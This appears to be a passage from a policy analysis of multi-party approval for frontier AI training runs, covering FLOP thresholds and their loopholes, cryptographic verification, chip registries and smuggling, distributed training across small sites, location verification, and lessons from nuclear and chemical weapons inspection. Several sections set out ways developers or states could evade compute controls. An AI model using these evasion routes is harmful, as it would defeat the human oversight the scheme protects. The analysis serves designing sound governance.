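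Sampling works well against large violations. If 1% of steps are false and the auditor checks 1,000 randomly chosen steps, the chance of missing every false step is about 0.00004. If only one step in 100,000 is false, the same audit has a 1% chance of finding it. That low detection rate is acceptable for a FLOP limit, since a developer would need many extra steps to exceed the limit by much.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, by mid-2029. Of the 13 open problems they list, the riskiest is that nobody has produced such a proof for the backward pass of a full language model, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights. If that turned out to be infeasible, they would have to redesign the protocol. The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and runs across several data centres, so even if it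 arrived on time, it would cover only part of how developers build frontier models. They make a good case that the cost could be far lower than experts thought, but the timetable depends on research that could fail.

### A run approved at 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose several governments approve a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the 25,000-chip cluster from earlier sections. The run would take 116 days, and each chip would perform 4 × 10²¹ operations. Each guarantee processor's list of counts would take about 700 kilobytes. If the power failed, the developer could restart from a checkpoint that carried a signed copy of the list, so the count would continue from the same point and the governments would not have to sign again. The processors would stop the chips when the count reached 10²⁶ FLOP.

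To check the code and data, a verifier could divide the run into 10,000 segments and replay some of them. If 5% of the segments were false, replaying 60 would give a 95% chance of catching at least one, assuming that replaying a false segment always revealed it. Those 60 segments are only 0.6% of the run, but replaying them would still occupy a neutral cluster of 1,000 similar chips for 17 days. For a model the size of Llama 3.1, storing the weights at all 10,000 checkpoints would take about eight petabytes, but the developer could store less if the verifier chose segments during the run and let it delete the other checkpoints.

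| Fact about the run | What the chips could check |
|---|---|
| Operations performed | The total, if the counters are secure and outside data has a known source |
| Size of the cluster | How many chips exchange data |
| Code, data and starting weights | Whether they match the approved fingerprints |
| Purpose of the model | Nothing |
| Later use of the model | Nothing, once a copy leaves the controlled chips |
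| Danger of the model | Only its score on tests that the approvers have specified |

Shavit notes that training a model for criminal misuse takes the same hardware as training one for social benefit, and that the two differ at most in code and data. Often they may not differ at all, because the same finished model can help both a chemistry student and someone who wants to make a weapon. Shavit adds that people can copy a finished model undetectably and run it on consumer hardware.

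### The threshold as a stand-in for danger

A FLOP limit is useful only if runs above it are more dangerous than runs below it. Baker and colleagues stress that proving a model was trained with fewer operations than the limit does not show that the limit achieves its purpose.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) identifies several ways to get a more capable model without crossing a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs (distillation), or enlarge a model it has already trained. Enlarging a model saves an estimated 20% to 76% of the compute, so a run that would normally need 10²⁶ FLOP could take as little as 2.4 × 10²⁵. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest applying the EU's rules to enlarged models from 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the usual threshold.

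Training after the main run can also have a large effect for little compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that training a model to reason for longer can improve its performance significantly while using extremely little compute.

Petrie and Aarne's method of counting could close some of these gaps. If a larger model's outputs carried their list of counts, the compute behind that model would also count towards any smaller model trained on those outputs. But then almost any descendant of a frontier model would be over the threshold, including one that a hospital had fine-tuned in an afternoon. The approvers would need a criterion other than FLOP to decide which descendants required permission.

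Inference, the running of a finished model, creates a different problem because the compute it uses isn't included in the training count. For a model trained efficiently with 10²⁴ FLOP, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that inference takes about 10¹¹ FLOP per request. A developer could use a thousand times as much to get better answers. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing threshold regime is based on training compute and none places an obligation on inference.

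Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that extra inference could break the whole approach, because it might make a model below the threshold as capable as one above it. Ord says the main limitation is that many techniques stop improving results after a certain point, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute might not be able to use most of it. One possible remedy is a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models that have had the extra training needed to benefit from heavy inference.

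Over time, there are also reasons both to raise and to lower a threshold. Ansari reports that the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, and that other researchers want the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that it continues to single out the most advanced models. Raising the threshold also keeps the number of regulated developers manageable. But algorithmic progress makes any fixed limit more permissive, so the threshold would have to be lowered to keep the permitted level of danger constant.

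Defenders of thresholds can reply that the developers with the most compute still lead. A better algorithm helps everyone, but a developer with ten times as many chips can apply it at ten times the scale. Shavit thinks the most concerning runs may well remain those near the frontier, since they produce new capabilities that society has had no time to prepare for. A threshold that catches these runs would give governments early warning, even if others could reproduce the results more cheaply a few years later.

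This is a good argument for examining the largest runs most closely, with a threshold that changes as the technology does. It is a weaker argument for using a fixed limit to keep a capability out of reach. A state whose large run is vetoed also keeps its chips. It can use them for many smaller experiments, further training of permitted models and heavy inference, and might still lead without asking for approval again.

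### Informing approvers without revealing secrets

To judge whether a run is dangerous, approvers would want to know about its data, its training methods and how earlier models performed in tests. The same information gives a developer its competitive advantage, and some approvers may be governments that want to build a rival model. For a military project, even the existence of the run could be secret.

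Shavit's solution is a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of its training transcript. It later loads the transcript itself into the cluster, which confirms that the hashes match, replays some segments and reports whether they passed. Shavit expects such clusters to be difficult to maintain because they must reproduce training on the same kind of hardware as the developer's.

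*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, assumes that there will be no chip that both sides trust and that the verifier may be a hostile state trying to steal the developer's weights and code. Confidential data would never leave the developer's site, even in encrypted form. Random samples would go into an isolated room there, where computers from different suppliers would each run the same checks and release only an answer in an agreed format.

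Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal even less. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor could work out the model's number of layers and approximate size, but little else about its structure.

All of these methods work best for a precise question, such as whether a run stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP or whether the model scored below a certain mark on an agreed test. The working draft argues that total FLOP would be of little use for checking compliance with many of the rules that states might want, such as a ban on certain uses. An approver worried about an unfamiliar training method may also not know what to ask until its experts have seen the details.

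Approvers could get better evidence by licensing a run in stages. They might sign for the first 10²⁵ FLOP, have the isolated computers test the resulting checkpoint, and then decide whether to sign for more. They would then be judging an actual model instead of a plan. But each pause would leave thousands of expensive chips idle or doing other work, and each test would give a hostile approver another chance to delay.

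False alarms can also force a developer to reveal secrets. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that undetected hardware faults would corrupt between 100 and 1,000 results in a run the size of Llama 3.1's. A failed check could come from one of these faults, a bug in the verifier's software or an attempt to cheat, so a state that cheated could blame the hardware. The working draft therefore calls for an agreed procedure in which the developer discloses progressively more until the parties can establish the cause. Under this procedure, an honest state might have to show its code to a rival to clear itself.

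Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues warn in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2025) that governments could use monitoring hardware to spy on people doing legitimate work. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would spare most users but include the military projects that states most want to hide. Exempting those projects would protect their secrets but leave rivals with no assurance about the runs they have most reason to fear.

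## Chips and states outside the scheme

A veto binds only chips that check for signed approval. Chips without this check leave a gap in the scheme whatever governments have agreed, and governments that exempt military projects deliberately create another. Changing the voting rule from 1-of-5 to 5-of-5 has no effect on chips without the check, so it cannot increase coverage, the share of the world's relevant chips that is subject to the scheme.

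Chips can fall outside a scheme because they were sold before it began, because they were smuggled or their owners lost track of them, because a state that never joined made them, or because they are in clusters too small to require registration. A remedy for one gap often does nothing for the others. For example, a check built into every new American chip would not affect chips already sold or those China makes.

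### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, bases such estimates on company accounts, trade data and press reports. Because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also measures the stock in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100. Most of these estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

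Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and the capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024.

AI compute is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71% of it at the end of 2025. By country, 72% of the compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including China's own production, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The largest single data centre held about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months.

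A registry could cover most of the world's AI compute with the inventories of five American companies, but the remaining compute could still be enough for a developer that wants to avoid approval.

### How small a gap is enough

Suppose a developer wants to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 116 days on chips outside the scheme. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The world's stock is 22 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts 660,000 at roughly 3% of the stock at the end of 2025, which implies this total.
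- Each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. That is a fifth of its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives as 1.979 × 10¹⁵.
- The chips are in one data centre with fast links, and breakdowns cost no extra time.

The run then needs the same 25,000 chips as the cluster in earlier sections, or about one in every 880. The last column of the table assumes that the stock grew 2.6-fold during 2026, in line with Epoch AI's latest annual growth figure, to 57 million chips.

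| Size of run | H100s needed for 116 days | Share of 22 million | Share of 57 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,500 | 0.011% | 0.004% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 25,000 | 0.11% | 0.04% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 250,000 | 1.1% | 0.4% |

A census that found 99.9% of the 2025 stock would miss 22,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete the 10²⁶ run in about 130 days. Around 8,000 would be enough if the run lasted a year.

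Even a small percentage of the chips would be hard to collect. At the H100's launch price of $34,000, 25,000 of them would cost $850 million, and the owner would have to hide a large building or divide the chips among many small ones. The share of chips needed also rises with the compute threshold, so a scheme that governed only runs of 10²⁷ FLOP or more could tolerate ten times as many missing chips.

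### Finding and replacing old chips

No chip on sale today checks for multi-party approval, so a scheme would cover no chips at first. Governments could locate and monitor existing chips, add a check to them, or wait for new chips to replace them.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the most demanding chip census in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their agreement would be led by the United States and China. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000) together outside a monitored facility. Police and intelligence agencies would look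 for existing chips using sales records, mandatory declarations, electricity data, tips from insiders and inspections. New chips would be easier to track because few factories make them.

After the census, a registry would record every sale, transfer and disposal. It could show that a registered chip had disappeared, but not that the census had missed a chip. Governments would need an independent total to compare with the declarations, ideally one based on the manufacturers' serial numbers. Epoch AI's estimates are too rough for this, since an error of even 1% is 220,000 H100-equivalents.

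Retrofits have a similar limit, because engineers can modify only the chips that owners hand over or that inspectors find. Many deployed chips also lack the firmware features that licensing and location checks need, as Robi Rahman, also at MIRI, points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

Waiting for older chips to fall out of use would take years. For leading chips since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. However, developers usually abandon a chip while it still works, because newer ones cost less to run for the same work. A developer who could not get approval would have good reason to keep using the old chips.

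A strict treaty might even extend the useful life of old chips. If hardware, software and budgets are all improving, a very long run makes little sense, because a developer that starts later with better equipment will finish first. Rahman uses a formula for the longest sensible run,

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment. With today's rates, T is about four and a half months. With the much slower rates that Rahman assumes under MIRI's agreement, it is about two years. Over two years, 10²⁶ FLOP takes only about 3,900 H100s.

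Growth in the total stock does not solve this problem either, because for a fixed FLOP threshold the number of uncovered chips matters more than their share. If every new chip contained the check from the end of 2026 and the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, old chips would make up only 2% of it after four years. But they would still amount to 57 million H100-equivalents, minus any that had broken or been scrapped. Even if half of them went out of use every two years, it would take more than 20 years for their number to fall below 25,000.

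### Smuggling under US export controls

US export controls are the best available evidence of how well governments can keep track of AI chips. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence from the Commerce Department to sell advanced chips to China. The department tightened the rules in 2023. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but it lifted that restriction in July. The Trump administration later decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a 25% payment, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China.

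Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI compute. The estimate combines two methods. The first starts from public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false claims and undetected cases, giving a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles, giving a median of about 700,000.

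The detection rate is the weakest number in Epoch AI's first method. Nobody has measured it for chips, so Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of diverted compute has been detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its two methods roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, although both rely heavily on journalists' reporting.

Official trade statistics also suggest large losses. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found much less in shipment records, tracing 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million in total. Smugglers have relabelled chips as tea or toys, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank.

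In the largest prosecution, the US Justice Department accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025. By the time prosecutors announced the charges in March 2026, there had been enough time to complete two four-month training runs, one after the other.

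A chip registry can be wrong even when someone counts the chips. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The difference of about 50,000 is twice the number of chips in the worked example, though it does not prove that those processors went to China.

Even Epoch AI's low estimate of 290,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be enough for eleven clusters of that size. Many of the chips went to separate buyers in batches of dozens or hundreds, so this doesn't mean eleven secret clusters exist. A government could collect the chips more easily than a private group could.

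The comparison is in some ways unfair to an approval scheme. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so American investigators get no help at the destination. If China joined a scheme, its police could look for unregistered chips, and private smuggling would probably fall. A working approval check would also make smuggled chips less attractive, as Belfield intends. Neither measure would help against a member government that secretly buys older chips for its own project.

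Export controls also leave a gap that an approval check would close. Chinese companies can generally rent restricted chips in data centres outside China, because the chips never enter the country. If the chips required signatures to run, that requirement would apply no matter who rented them.

### Location verification

A chip could help investigators by proving roughly where it is. In the usual proposal, a server at a known location sends the chip a nonce, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than the speed of light, c, so if the reply arrives time t after the server sends the nonce, the chip is at most ct/2 away. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

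This property holds only while the key stays inside the chip. An owner who extracted the key could answer from an ordinary computer in an approved country while the chip worked elsewhere. An owner could also disconnect the chip. Rahman argues correctly that the authorities would be alerted if large numbers of chips stopped responding, but they would still have to find the chips.

A US Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to guard against diversion, is close to becoming law. As of 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

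News reports disagree about whether the Chip Security Act requires location tracking. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says location verification is mandatory, while ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* says the act does not force companies to add tracking or remote shut-off. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March supports the second reading. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the Commerce Department could choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

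The technology seems to be less of an obstacle than the industry has suggested. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him in technical discussions that it could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing and that the company did not respond to requests for comment.

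The committee's text applies to chips that companies export from the United States or transfer within foreign countries. It would therefore not cover chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is. Other governments in an approval scheme would want at least as much information about those chips as about exported ones.

### Chips that non-members make

Membership matters most for the governments that host the chip supply chain. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all leading AI chips. Three companies in South Korea and the United States make most of the chips' high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. If these four governments joined, they could require an approval check in nearly every new chip made outside China.

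China has a separate AI chip supply chain, led by Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output will be equivalent to 23 million. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, and some of its 2026 production depends on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. If it had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

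These figures are reassuring if the aim is to keep a non-member behind the leading American companies, but much less so if the aim is to keep it below a fixed threshold. On paper, Huawei makes enough chips for the cluster in the worked example about every ten days, though its less mature software might stretch that to several weeks. Even 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output would equal 230,000 H100s, enough for nine such clusters. Controls on memory and machinery can slow China's progress, but they could not prevent it from training above 10²⁶ FLOP if it stayed outside the scheme.

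A scheme without China would also lose much of its purpose for the states inside it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not restrain anyone else, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up.

### Training on many small clusters

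MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is meant to leave ordinary users alone while making unregistered frontier training impractical. The original definition treated chips as one cluster if they were in the same place, had links faster than 25 gigabits per second between machines, or worked together over a network. It therefore already barred developers from spreading one run across many small sites. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that inspectors who found one site might not be able to prove that it belonged to a larger operation.

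Developers once assumed that ordinary internet connections were far too slow for training one model across several sites. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy for a while before the sites combine their changes, so they exchange much less data. Rahman simulated such training with no site above MIRI's limit, home broadband between sites, and up to two years to finish. The last column below gives the size of an efficient run in one data centre that would produce an equally good model.

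| Nominal size of run | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent efficient run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Rahman concludes that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold, even with hardware below every proposed monitoring limit. The conclusion is strongest for the smaller runs, because the cost rises steeply towards 10²⁶ FLOP and a run of that size only produces a model as good as one trained efficiently with a fifth of the compute. The largest published distributed run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the last row extrapolates by a factor of about 200. Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty at that scale and some assumptions that favour the evader, such as an unlimited supply of good training data.

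MIRI's limit has a weakness even without distributed training. At the speed assumed in the worked example, a single unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would pass the agreement's 10²² FLOP approval threshold in 18 days and could reach 4 × 10²³ FLOP in two years. Enforcing the approval requirement for small runs would therefore depend largely on people reporting themselves.

As a partial remedy, MIRI has added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, which lets a small site hold a larger model. Under the new limit, an evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. MIRI writes that this nearly doubles the cost, while Rahman's later paper gives an increase of roughly 50% for a 10²⁵ FLOP run.

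More sites also mean more workers who might talk. Rahman recommends rewards for whistleblowers, which need no new hardware and would work immediately. In May 2026, the US Senate passed a similar measure for export violations, which would pay informants 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. MIRI argues that an evader would need tens of thousands of sites and could not keep all the technicians quiet. But in Rahman's simulation, an evader needs only 34 sites for 10²⁵ FLOP, or perhaps 170 with the memory limit, and a disciplined organisation might keep the workers at that many sites quiet.

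Rahman considers a chip registry with location verification especially effective against distributed training, because such training is inefficient and so needs more chips in total. Large purchases would also leave financial records. Monitoring internet traffic would probably fail, since the sites send little data and can disguise it. Rahman rejects limits on internet speed because governments would have to impose them on ordinary households.

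A guarantee processor could enforce a limit on connection speed at the chip. In Rahman's simulation, cutting the connection from 100 to 10 megabits per second raises the hardware cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. Petrie and colleagues propose letting small clusters with slow outside connections compute freely. "Slow" would have to mean slower than home broadband, or the exemption would permit the kind of training that Rahman describes. Chips that attached a full list of operation counts to everything they sent would not need a speed limit, because the total would travel with the data from site to site.

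These protections do not cover chips without a guarantee processor. For those chips, Rahman rates a registry with location verification as highly effective against private evaders but only moderately effective against states, and rates whistleblower programmes as weak against states. A government running its own secret project would control the local police and the electricity records, and could treat whistleblowers as spies.

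## Finding violations: what arms inspection shows

A government that trains a model on chips that don't check for signatures breaks the agreement, but the voting record does not show it. The other parties then depend on verification, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines broadly as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. Verification comes after approval, which determines whether a run may start, and before enforcement, when the other parties know about a violation and must decide how to respond. A body can do one of these jobs without the others. For example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure nuclear material and report what they find, but they do not license reactors and cannot punish a state that hides something.

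### Finding a run before it ends

The detection probability is the chance that inspectors notice a violation of a given size, and it means little without a deadline. Suppose inspectors visit a data centre every 30 days and each visit has a 30% chance of exposing a forbidden run. Three visits would fall within the 116-day run from earlier sections, giving a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of exposing it. But if the other states need 60 days to confirm the finding, agree on a response and stop the run, only the visit on day 30 is early enough for them to stop it, so the chance of a useful detection falls to 30%. Inspectors would have to visit about every 18 days to bring it back to 66%.

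Late detection is more useful in nuclear inspection than it would be for AI training. Inspectors who discover a year late that plutonium is missing can still demand its return, and the state may not yet have made a bomb. If inspectors discover a prohibited training run that late, the developer may already have copied the finished model to other sites, and the discovery would not undo the training. Late detection could still deter a state that cares about its reputation, and it would warn other states that a rival has a new model.

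Tests that catch more violations usually raise more false alarms too. If one of 1,000 large data centres hosted a forbidden run, a test that catches 90% of forbidden runs and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites would produce about 50 false alarms, so each alarm would have less than a 2% chance of being real. A site that also failed a second, independent test of the same quality would have about a 25% chance of hosting the run. Each remaining false alarm could send foreign inspectors into a building that holds commercial or military secrets. These error rates are illustrative. Ansari points out that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use.

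Inspectors also need to establish who is responsible for a violation. A company from one country can rent a data centre in another, and the company's government can deny knowing about the run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers could rent capacity abroad to escape checks on where chips are located or shipped.

### Accounting for nuclear material

The IAEA has more experience of verification than any other international body. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept its safeguards on all their nuclear material. Plant operators keep accounts, and inspectors check them by measuring the material, examining seals and reviewing camera footage. For each accounting period, they calculate

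material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

If the result is well above the expected measurement error, the operator has to explain it.

The agency defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). The agency also sets timeliness goals, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

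Measurement error limits what inspectors can prove from nuclear material accounts. A large reprocessing plant can separate eight tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% measurement error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, which is why the International Atomic Energy Agency adds cameras, seals and continuous monitoring there.

Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects with serial numbers, but counting them is less informative. Diverting plutonium leaves less of it in the store, while diverting computing time leaves the number of chips unchanged. Inspectors who counted every chip in January and again in June would find none missing, even if the state had used them for a forbidden run that spring.

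A significant quantity of compute would therefore have to be defined by both the number of chips and how long they run. At the speed assumed earlier, 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.9 million H100-days. An owner could reach that total with 25,000 chips in 116 days or 100,000 chips in 29 days. A timeliness goal of one month would be useful in the smaller data centre but too slow in the larger one. As data centres grow, inspectors would have to visit more often or leave instruments that measure continuously.

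### Sites that nobody declared

Material accounting covers only what a state has declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq carried out part of a secret weapons programme at Tuwaitha, a site where IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared material. Their job was to confirm the declaration, and they had little right to inspect the buildings next door.

The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text its board approved in 1997. States that accept it must report on places that may hold no nuclear material, such as workshops that make centrifuges for enriching uranium. They must also admit inspectors on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if the inspectors are already at the site. But each state chooses whether to accept the protocol. Iran applied it voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and provisionally from 2016 until it stopped in 2021.

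Even with these powers, inspectors have depended on others to tell them where to look. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. In September 2009, Iran told the agency about another plant, at Fordow, a few days before the American, British and French leaders made it public. Their intelligence services had been watching the site for some time.

Governments decide when to share such information, and they may withhold it to protect a source or act alone. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in September 2007, but the agency did not receive the intelligence about it until the following April, after Syria had cleared the site. Intelligence can also be wrong. In early 2003, the United States insisted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and it invaded even though inspectors had correctly reported no evidence of this.

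An approval scheme would face these problems too. A state might learn of a rival's hidden data centre from intercepted messages, and would have to either show them to the other approvers and lose the source, or ask the approvers to take its word. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that partly avoids this choice by supporting independent verification by the United States and China. Each government could reach its own conclusion about compliance, though it might still fail to convince anyone else.

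### Iran since June 2025

Recent events in Iran show how quickly inspectors' information becomes outdated when they cannot enter. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate fully over undeclared material at several sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that 17 months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

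The agency's report of 13 November 2026, which appears in Persian in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), describes how inspectors' access ended. The agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began and decided at the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July 2025, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, although the agency's head says no state can suspend its safeguards agreement. The two sides agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo that September. According to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iran took no steps to carry them out and declared the agreement dead on 20 November. More strikes on nuclear sites followed in a war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

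Before the first attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. ThePrint, an Indian news site, carried a February 2026 report that this was enough for ten weapons by the agency's standard, if Iran enriched it further. At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than ten significant quantities of 25 kg each.

The agency's timeliness goal for such material is one month. By February 2026, it was already reporting a "loss of continuity of knowledge" over declared material at the affected sites (BSS, *UN nuclear watchdog calls on Iran to cooperate 'constructively'*, 2026). Without seals, cameras or visits, inspectors can't connect what they last measured to what they may eventually find.

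None of this proves that Iran has diverted uranium to a weapon. Tabnak stresses that the November report shows only that the agency cannot rule out diversion. Iran's critics have tried to make the refusal of access an issue in itself. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Tehran of "stonewalling". Two of the governments with the most at stake had bombed the sites they wanted inspected, which gave Iran a security argument for keeping inspectors out.

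In 17 months without access, a state could complete four consecutive 116-day training runs. The parties to an approval scheme would need to agree in advance how long a state may exclude inspectors before the others treat its refusal as a violation. If chips need a licence to operate, the approvers could refuse to renew it without a recent inspection, which is not possible with uranium. A state that shut inspectors out would then lose the use of its licensed chips, but it could keep using any unlicensed ones, which inspectors would most want to find.

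### Who has to vote before inspectors go in

Treaties also differ in what it takes to send inspectors to a suspicious site. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours and only by a three-quarters majority of all its members, or 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

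Under Article IV of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council vote for it. The Council has 96 hours to decide.

If about 40% of each council supported an inspection, 30% opposed it and the rest abstained, the chemical council's inspection would go ahead, because only 12 members would vote to stop it and 31 are needed. The test-ban council's would not, because only 20 members would vote for it and 30 are needed. Abstentions therefore help the accuser on the chemical council and the accused on the test-ban council. Governments that want to avoid offending either side often abstain, so the choice of default could settle many close cases.

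A treaty can guard against frivolous accusations by making inspections hard to start, without also making them easy to interrupt. Once a test-ban inspection has started, the team must send a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless a majority of the council votes to end it.

No chemical challenge inspection has taken place since the convention came into force in 1997, even though the default favours inspection and governments have repeatedly accused each other of violations. A government must first request an inspection. It may then have to reveal what it knows, risks embarrassment if the team finds nothing, and may face a retaliatory request about its own laboratories. After reports of chemical attacks in Syria, the convention's inspectors investigated through special missions instead.

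The test-ban rule has never been used either, because the treaty is not in force. It cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that have not. Its monitoring network already operates, however, and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. A nuclear explosion sends shock waves through the ground that stations thousands of kilometres away can record. Training produces no comparable signal, so an AI agreement would have to rely more on inspections, and a rule that makes them rare would weaken it more.

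The default, whether an inspection needs approval or goes ahead unless the council stops it, would matter even more in a small council. Scher and colleagues would start with an Executive Council of two members, the United States and China. If both had to approve an inspection, the accused could always block it. If both had to agree to stop one, either could inspect the other at will. Excluding the accused from the vote would leave the accuser to decide alone. Larger councils allow compromises between these extremes, but they also bring in states that may have their own reasons to see inside a rival's data centre.

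### What inspectors would find at the door

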